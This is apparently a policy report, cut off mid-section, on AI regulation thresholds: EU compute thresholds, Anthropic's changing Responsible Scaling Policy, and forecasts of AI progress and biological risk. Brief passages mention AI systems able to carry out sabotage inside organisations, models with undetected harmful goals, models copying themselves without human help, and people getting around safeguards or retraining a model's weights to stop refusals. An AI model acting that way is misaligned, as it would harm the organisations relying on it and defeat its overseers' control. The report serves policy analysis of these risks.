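In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1 on several tests. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that the episode led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold.

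One reason is that developers keep finding better training methods, so a given ability takes less compute each year. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Under the European Commission's guidance, the developer must count the compute it used to generate those answers, unless they are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the large model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spends 10²⁴ generating answers and uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to train a small model on them. The small model's total is 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, although it has gained much of the large model's ability.

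The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. A rule like this depends on knowing where a model's training data came from, which is harder to establish than how many chips a company used.

A third change is that developers now get better results by using more compute when people run a model. A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers, and working for longer often improves the answer. None of this computation counts towards a training threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model can also become more capable after release if users pay for it to work longer, even though its training compute stays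 the same.

Erben and colleagues add that the stages of development have become harder to separate. Compute once went mostly into a single long training phase. Developers now also have models generate training data or learn by practising against themselves, which mostly consists of running models. The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and it isn't obvious how much of this work the word covers. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all compute that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions.

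More compute no longer reliably means a better model, even within one company. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about five months earlier. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, where extra compute was bringing larger gains.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve closer review. On this view, it doesn't matter much if some of them turn out to be harmless, since the review will show that.

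Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using them to track a particular level of ability over time, because better training methods keep changing how much compute that level requires. They still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release.

Most experts seem to accept a limited role of this kind. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists how far they agreed with 98 statements about AI thresholds. Researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD ran the survey together. The respondents were divided on what compute thresholds should do. Some valued them because they are easy to measure and verify, while others thought that companies could game them and that they would soon become ineffective. But they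 widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

They also generally agreed that there should be several kinds of threshold for different purposes, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They thought outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Many worried about conflicts of interest, since a company may underestimate a risk in order to stay below the threshold.

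The survey is better evidence about how experts think thresholds should work than about whether to have them. It included no direct question about whether thresholds were appropriate, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they were. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, and only 116 of those finished. They answered in September and October 2024, before the release of DeepSeek's R1, which became the sceptics' best example.

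False alarms are a weak objection to using compute as a first filter, because a developer can contest the classification and the duties are modest compared with the cost of training. Misses are a much stronger objection, because a model below the threshold gets no further scrutiny unless there is a second test that doesn't depend on compute. The European Commission's power to designate models is such a test, so the case for keeping the compute threshold depends partly on the Commission's willingness to use that power.

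### Whether to raise or lower the number

Almost everyone agrees that lawmakers should revise compute thresholds as the technology changes. It is less clear in which direction.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, while the compute used to train the leading models grows fivefold a year. After three years, an ability that used to require 10²⁵ FLOP requires only about 4 × 10²³, and the leading models use 125 times as much compute as before. A regulator who worries about that ability should lower the threshold 27-fold, while one who wants to keep supervising only the leading models should raise it 125-fold.

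The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the compute threshold. Raising it would also keep the number of supervised models manageable. If years of widespread use have shown that models at the old threshold cause no large-scale harm, there is little point in supervising dozens of them.

The case against raising the threshold is that a model doesn't become safer because a rival releases a better one. If an ability could help someone carry out a serious attack in 2023, it can still do so in 2027 unless defences have improved. More people will also have it by then, because training such a model will have become cheap. A regulator that raises the threshold should therefore have some evidence that the models it stops supervising are safe, such as test results or a record of use without serious harm.

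A threshold that follows the largest training run would save lawmakers from repeated revisions. On Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would now be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's list reach that level. That is fewer than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues have in mind, although the list is out of date and another eight entries have no numerical estimate. Such a threshold would also be awkward as law, because a developer could not be sure of its duties without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, which they usually keep secret. One company could also train a single enormous model and so free most of its competitors from supervision.

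Lawmakers could instead write a schedule of increases into the law, for example multiplying the threshold by five every January. Developers would know the threshold years ahead. But this is a forecast-based policy, and it fails if growth slows. If the threshold started at a tenth of the largest training run and the largest run only doubled each year, then after three years no model would reach the threshold.

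The remaining option is to review the number regularly. In California, a state department recommends changes each year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The European procedure is faster. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training runs grow by about half in three months and more than double in six, so the delay matters less than whether the Commission starts the process.

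### What the Commission has done

The European Commission doesn't appear to have started updating the threshold for "systemic" AI models. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Luca Bertuzzi of the regulatory news service MLex reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. He also reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, was among the experts who supported a revision.

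Nine months later the Commission still had not committed itself, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. By then people expected dozens of models to pass the threshold within months. In April 2026 the Commission's guidance still gave 10²⁵ FLOP as the current threshold and named no model that the Commission had designated on the basis of the model's abilities. There is no sign that either has changed since.

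The Commission has said it could change the number or add other thresholds alongside it. A second compute threshold could, for example, keep light duties at 10²⁵ FLOP and reserve heavier ones for larger models. This would suit the disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold, since a regulator could still monitor models at the old level while concentrating its staff on the leading ones.

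Companies that have spent money complying with one threshold will resent a sudden change, and raising the threshold would release models from supervision before the Commission has learned much from supervising them. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety and security at companies the Commission has not named, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

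Still, the law says the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary but doesn't specify when that is. The Commission could settle this in advance by adopting a trigger for review. For example, it could promise to reconsider the threshold whenever more than 20 companies have a model above it, or whenever a model below it matches the previous year's leading models on an agreed set of tests. Meeting the first condition would indicate that the threshold had become too low for the staff available, and meeting the second would indicate that it was missing capable models.

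### Waiting for standards

The AI Act also contains rules that start on fixed dates, and the EU briefly considered replacing the date with a condition for rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assisting the police. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside products such as medical devices, but the technical standards describing how companies can comply were late.

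The European Commission proposed that the rules start after a transition period, which would begin once it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready. The delay would be limited to 16 months for uses such as employment and policing, and 12 months for AI inside products, whether or not the standards existed.

The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 instead sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These are the latest dates that the Commission's proposal would have allowed.

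The two versions therefore differ only if the standards are ready early, in which case the proposal would have protected people sooner. The fixed date instead lets companies plan and avoids disputes over whether the standards are good enough. A condition that depends on one institution's judgement also gives everyone affected a reason to lobby that institution. But if the standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to comply without them or lawmakers will have to postpone the rules again.

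## Capability thresholds in AI company safety policies

Regulators can use training compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but compute doesn't measure what a model can do. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have written rules based on a model's abilities. In these if-then commitments, a company promises to have specified protections in place if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. The companies adopted the first of these rules voluntarily. Each chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and kept the right to change its rules.

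### The case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, set out the case for it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. Its main example is chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make them, and very few of those want to. An AI model that could advise as well as a human expert would give that knowledge to anyone who could use the model.

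The commitment begins with a "tripwire capability", Karnofsky's term for a capability threshold. In the example, it is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky pictures someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The threshold might be met if this person, with coaching, had a more than 10 per cent chance of success.

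If a model has this ability, its developer must meet two conditions. It must reliably keep determined users from getting the dangerous advice, and it must make terrorists very unlikely to get hold of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even store it. Karnofsky says this probably means pausing development once tests show that a model is close to having the ability.

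As with other threshold rules, people who disagree about timing can accept the same commitment. Karnofsky points out that those who doubt dangerous models will ever arrive would expect the commitment to require little beyond testing. But this agreement depends on the tests being conclusive. If they can't rule out the danger, the doubters have to accept protections against something that nobody has shown to exist.

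A company also has to decide what to do if its rivals make no such promise. Karnofsky suggests an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a noncompliant rival is close to building a more capable model. METR proposes stricter wording, under which the company must first have exhausted other ways of reducing the danger and must tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development is no longer safe.

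Karnofsky thought the method was better suited to disasters that people can prevent in advance than to harms that build up over many small incidents. He saw voluntary promises as a way to try out rules that lawmakers could later make compulsory, perhaps within about two years. He did not expect companies to keep these promises for long when they could profit by moving faster.

### Tests that can only rule a danger out

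In the ideal test, novices would try to make a weapon with a model's help, and researchers would compare their results with those of a group that had no model. Nobody can run this test, because some participants might succeed. Researchers can run a safer version in which people attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, such as a germ that doesn't spread between humans, but this is slow and expensive.

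Human experts can help researchers design a quicker test. Researchers let volunteers chat with a specialist and record where the volunteers get stuck and which advice helps. They can then ask a model the same questions and compare its answers with the specialist's.

In 2024 most companies relied on simple tests, such as biology or chemistry questions, that were deliberately easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't answer them almost certainly can't coach someone through making a weapon. A model that answers well isn't necessarily dangerous, since someone can know a great deal of biology and still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work, but the company then needs another argument that the model is safe.

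Either result can also be wrong. A model may pass because it memorised similar questions during training, or fail because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

### Early-warning thresholds

Companies set early-warning thresholds below the level they consider dangerous because tests are imprecise and protections take time to put in place. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin in the lead-time formula.

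In its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computation. The company aimed for a sixfold margin between the level that would trigger its tests and the level it was worried about, and it repeated the tests each time effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that crossed the trigger just after one test could therefore grow almost fourfold before the next, leaving a margin of only about 1.5 times. The policy also called for tests every three months.

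How long a sixfold margin lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold annual growth as an illustration, and at that rate the margin lasts just under ten months. If the company tests every three months, it might not notice the crossing for the first three, which would leave nearly seven to respond. If it tested only at each fourfold increase in effective compute, it might have about two.

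Seven months may be too short to build protections from nothing. Anthropic first described the protections it calls ASL-3 in September 2023 and switched them on 20 months later, although it might have worked faster under pressure. An early-warning threshold that gives seven months' notice helps most if the company has already done much of the work on its protections.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it couldn't say precisely how far a tested model was from a dangerous one. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish a sixfold margin.

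Some early warnings trigger an investigation rather than immediate protections. When Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models in 2024, it set a low pass mark for dangerous knowledge. If a model had passed, experts would have read the transcripts and decided whether the risk was real or the pass mark was too cautious. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, the company would strengthen security once a model reached "high" risk or it predicted that one would. Acting on a forecast gives more time than waiting for a test result, provided that someone in the company is willing to make the prediction.

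### Three early policies

By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind, and 16 companies had promised to have one by a summit in France the following year. The three policies differed in what they required a company to do when a model reached a threshold.

| Company | Thresholds in 2024 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels, numbered upwards | Pause training or release until the protections for that level are ready |
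| OpenAI | Low, medium, high and critical, in each of four risk areas | Release only at medium or below and develop further only at high or below, after counting protections |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Choose protections case by case; if they aren't ready, hold the model back or take further precautions |

Google DeepMind left itself the most discretion because it did not say which protections each capability level required, though it said it meant to do so in a later version. OpenAI scored each model after taking its safeguards into account, so it could release a very capable model if they brought the score down to medium. Anthropic's policy was the most specific about what the company would do when a model reached a threshold, and its later history is the easiest to follow.

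### How Anthropic revised its policy

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs. ASL-3 applied to models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, with bioweapons as the first concern. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill in the details when it knew more about such models.

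| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set safety levels and promised to pause if protections were late |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Stopped fixing tests in advance and dropped the sixfold margin |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and dropped a promise to define each level's tests early |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Left sophisticated insiders out of the ASL-3 security standard |
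| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed the general promise to pause and added public goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold, revised a weapons threshold and strengthened outside review |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again and limited who sees unredacted risk reports |

The October 2024 version also weakened a threshold. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have required stricter protections. Anthropic decided that the level of this ability it had originally specified didn't justify them, so reaching that level would instead lead to more tests and faster preparation.

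The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop theft by technically sophisticated employees, and put the standard into effect the same month. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely if someone bypassed the safeguards than if an employee stole the weights. That argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned that a requirement is unnecessary or has found that it can't meet it in time.

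### Acting before the answer was clear

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it did not know whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reports that more than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, had by then joined the company and led the work on its new policy.

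The protections include classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report ways around the safeguards, and it limits how fast data can leave its network so that a thief would struggle to copy files as large as a model's weights. Trusted users, such as some researchers, can apply for exemptions.

Anthropic treated its failure to rule out the danger as enough reason to act. In the earlier cost example, a government should respond to a warning that is probably false if safeguards cost little compared with the harm. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's decision, since the company says it could run the ASL-3 protections at reasonable cost. A pause of several years would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

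### What worked and what failed

When Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, it published its own assessment of the first two and a half years (Anthropic, 2026). It said the policy had pushed the company to build better safeguards, especially the classifiers. Karnofsky explains that keeping a model from giving dangerous advice takes work from many departments and from the partners that offer the model on their own platforms, and that most of these people have other priorities. A written public commitment helped because it showed them that this work mattered to the company's leaders.

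Karnofsky is less sure that Anthropic chose the right work. He doubts that resistance to a narrow set of dangerous requests deserved so much effort, and he worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights came at the expense of ordinary security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is consistent with Karnofsky's worry, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI tools are finding problems on a similar scale across the industry.

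Anthropic also counts imitation as a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and some companies built similar classifiers. California, New York and the EU later required published safety frameworks. It is hard to know how much of this to credit to Anthropic's example, because METR and Karnofsky were urging other companies to adopt such policies at the same time.

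Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a capability threshold, it could show the evidence to governments and rival companies and ask them to act too. But the thresholds did not persuade others that the danger had arrived. Anthropic was in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that the risk was either low or high. Better studies did not resolve the ambiguity, because more powerful models were available by the time a laboratory trial finished.

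Some ambiguity was likely from the start because companies mostly used tests that were easier than the dangerous task. A model was bound to pass them before anyone could show that it was dangerous, which is how an early-warning threshold is supposed to work. Crossing such a threshold can justify a company's own precautions, but a government reluctant to regulate will want stronger evidence.

Governments were reluctant to act. Anthropic says that American federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth, and that action on safety was slow. This mattered because no company alone could provide the protections needed at later thresholds. For example, RAND said that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

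Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the expected protections ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Lowering the threshold, the usual remedy when the response time is longer than the lead time, would only have started the same pause sooner.

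### The policy since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The latest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It still has capability thresholds, but for the more advanced ones, Anthropic promises less than it recommends for the industry.

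Two weapons thresholds show how Anthropic's own commitments can differ from what it recommends for the industry. The first covers models that could help people with basic technical training make existing weapons. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects these to meet its industry recommendation. The second covers models that could stand in for the few hundred specialists able to design new weapons. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the industry have protections that would defeat even well-funded groups. Its own promise is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the threat.

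Another threshold depends partly on how people use a model. It applies when an organisation relies heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive material and enough independence to carry out sabotage. Testing a model before release can't settle whether it meets this condition, because it may do so in one organisation and not in another.

The policy can still require a delay. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that passes its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, Anthropic must delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic must match their protections or delay until it can.

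Neither case covers a close rival with weak protections, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to plan for. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when the policy doesn't require it. But METR's proposed escape clause required a company to justify continuing, whereas the new policy requires Anthropic to pause only if it has good evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack.

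Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, and it reports on whether it has met them. One goal is to build an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme do. The goals aren't binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't meet them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

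### Thresholds based on estimated risk

Under a capability threshold, a company acts when a model can do something dangerous, while under a risk threshold, it acts when it expects the model to cause too much harm even with protections in place. OpenAI's 2024 scores worked partly as risk thresholds. The 16 companies likewise promised to specify when a severe risk would become intolerable unless they reduced it.

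Suppose a company will release a model only if it expects less than one successful attack per century. It estimates that 200 people a year will try to make a weapon with the model's help, that 2 per cent of them will get past the safeguards and that 1 per cent of those will succeed. This gives 0.04 attacks a year, or one every 25 years, so the company must hold the model back. If better safeguards let only 0.4 per cent of people through, the estimate falls to one attack every 125 years, and the company can release the model even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

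A risk threshold therefore rewards good protections and is closer to what people care about, but the risk is hard to estimate. If each of the three original figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about one attack a year to one in almost 700 years, so a company that wants to release the model can usually defend an estimate that permits it.

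Anthropic has moved towards judging risk in this way, though mostly without a numerical limit. It used to list the protections for each level, but it now considers such lists too rigid for future models and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its argument from a series of claims. For example, it argues that severe hidden misalignment (a model having harmful goals that nobody has detected) is very unlikely, and that the company would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

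This lets a company use evidence that no single test could provide, but readers may interpret the conclusions differently. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another takes it to mean 1 in 1,000, the first thinks the danger is 50 times as probable as the second does. Neither can tell whether the company has crossed a threshold, because the policy doesn't state one in numbers.

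A company can also measure marginal risk, the risk that its own model adds to what already exists. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make little difference, and all five models stay on the market. Anthropic's policy allows such arguments but requires the company to also state the total risk. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

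### Whether a company can bind itself

The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or release catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, the company removed its promise to pause. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

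The critics' argument applies to any company policy of this kind. If a company can change the threshold, the test or the response whenever it likes, then whether it pauses depends on whether its leaders still want to. Outsiders might learn from the written threshold what the company currently intends, but they can't rely on it when pausing would be expensive, which is when it matters most.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding promise. But he thinks strict promises about a fast-changing technology often turn out to require the wrong things. He also thinks a public goal can motivate a company without the threat of a pause, because employees and leaders would be embarrassed to miss it.

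He also argues that the old promise made it harder to assess models honestly. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which would have badly hurt the company and, he believes, done little for the public. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold or that protections were on track, though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

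A severe consequence can tempt whoever judges a threshold to find that nobody has crossed it. This is a serious problem, and it supports the critics' case as much as Karnofsky's. One can respond by softening the consequence or by appointing a different judge. Anthropic mainly softened the consequence. Its policy provides for outside experts to review some risk reports and publish their views, but the chief executive and another company officer normally make the final decision.

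The evidence that embarrassment is enough to make a company keep to its goals comes mostly from ASL-3, whose protections were demanding but manageable. It is weak evidence about whether a company would keep to a goal that threatened its market position. Karnofsky himself, who has a financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage, doubts that any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy.

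Some defenders of the old policy would have preferred Anthropic to keep it and invoke an escape clause if necessary. Karnofsky thinks this would have gone badly. Because the evidence was ambiguous, he expected few people to be alarmed and other companies to learn that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thought that two conflicting plans would confuse the staff. But one advantage of waiting was that, to invoke METR's version of the clause, Anthropic would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe. It could rewrite the policy without telling them that.

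The original promise also wasn't the kind of rule Koh and Sanguanmoo look for, one that its maker will not later want to abandon. A company that expects to fall behind by pausing alone will want to abandon its promise just as the threshold approaches. Karnofsky himself concludes that society can't leave the problem to the companies. The laws in California and New York address only part of it, since they require large developers to publish safety frameworks but let them choose the thresholds.

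### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after removing the promise, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

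*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced these steps, calls them voluntary. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but he argues that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. Earlier that month, Anthropic had also declared that it had met its threshold for AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

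The six-week delay is evidence that a company may slow down without a binding promise. It is weaker evidence about what a company would do if safety required a pause of a year or more. Six weeks is significant when leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but Anthropic can tolerate it far more easily than the years Karnofsky thought the later protections might take.

Amodei also proposes a law under which regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they found unacceptable. A company could no longer escape a threshold by rewriting its own policy, and its rivals would face the same rule. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable and what regulators should do when tests can't show whether a model is dangerous.

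## Forecasts of AI progress and biological risk compared with results

When a test can't show whether a model is dangerous, companies and regulators have to rely partly on expert predictions. Researchers have compared several sets of predictions about AI with what happened. Most forecasters expected AI to pass difficult tests later than it did. They also expected AI to help novices in a biology laboratory much more than it did in a trial.

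### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 people entered a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They included specialists in these subjects and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the organisers summarised the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

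Three of the AI questions were about how well language models would score on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Another was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

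| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would occur, but that calculation treats the questions as unrelated. Language models improved faster than people expected, and this affected all four results. The table is therefore good evidence that the forecasters misjudged the pace of AI progress between 2022 and 2025, but weaker evidence that they will always misjudge it in the same direction.

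The forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but only 10,000 tonnes were removed. A planner who responded to the AI results by assuming faster progress in every technology would have made these two forecasts less accurate.

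Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and assuming the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A government that commissions a forecast should therefore first ask what the trend implies, then ask the forecasters why they expect something different.

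### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about a test of hard programming problems. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

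The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a small test. A reader commenting on the results pointed out that it contained 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, so each extra problem solved added almost 7 percentage points. The panel members also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast a stricter version of the time horizon, based on 80 per cent success instead of 50. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before the survey closed. The increase from 1.5 hours to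 that figure was more than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by December.

Some forecasters have done better. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
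| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and the one for software repairs was too high. These forecasters had several advantages over the 2022 group. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three, they could see how fast language models were improving, and most had worked in AI or studied it. They also expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The comparison can't show which of these advantages mattered most.

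Forecasters were worse at predicting events outside the tests. The survey gave them a baseline revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had worse data on real-world effects than on test scores. This is a problem for governments, which mostly want to predict real-world effects.

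The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise. But companies set these ratings themselves, and *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* in the Hindustan Times reports that several AI companies tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out such help. The forecasters may have underestimated the companies' caution as well as the models' abilities.

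### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

The results so far don't show that the people who best predicted last year's test scores can also be trusted on the next 20 years. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

The 2025 survey gave a similar result. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents as a group predicted test scores about right and expected human-level AI in 2030. Respondents who expected it after 2030 predicted the scores about equally well, so the scores don't help anyone choose between the dates. The same source says one might "naively" conclude from the group's accuracy that AI was on track for 2030.

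In spring 2026 the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If that happened, the expert's median date was 2050. The panel defined AGI as a system that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. This standard is easier to meet than the one in the 2025 survey, yet the panel's date was 20 years later. Legislators who tied a law's starting date to the arrival of AGI would have to choose between these forecasts, with little help from forecasters' track records.

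### Estimating the risk of an epidemic

Governments need forecasts of AI's abilities and of how much danger each ability would bring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

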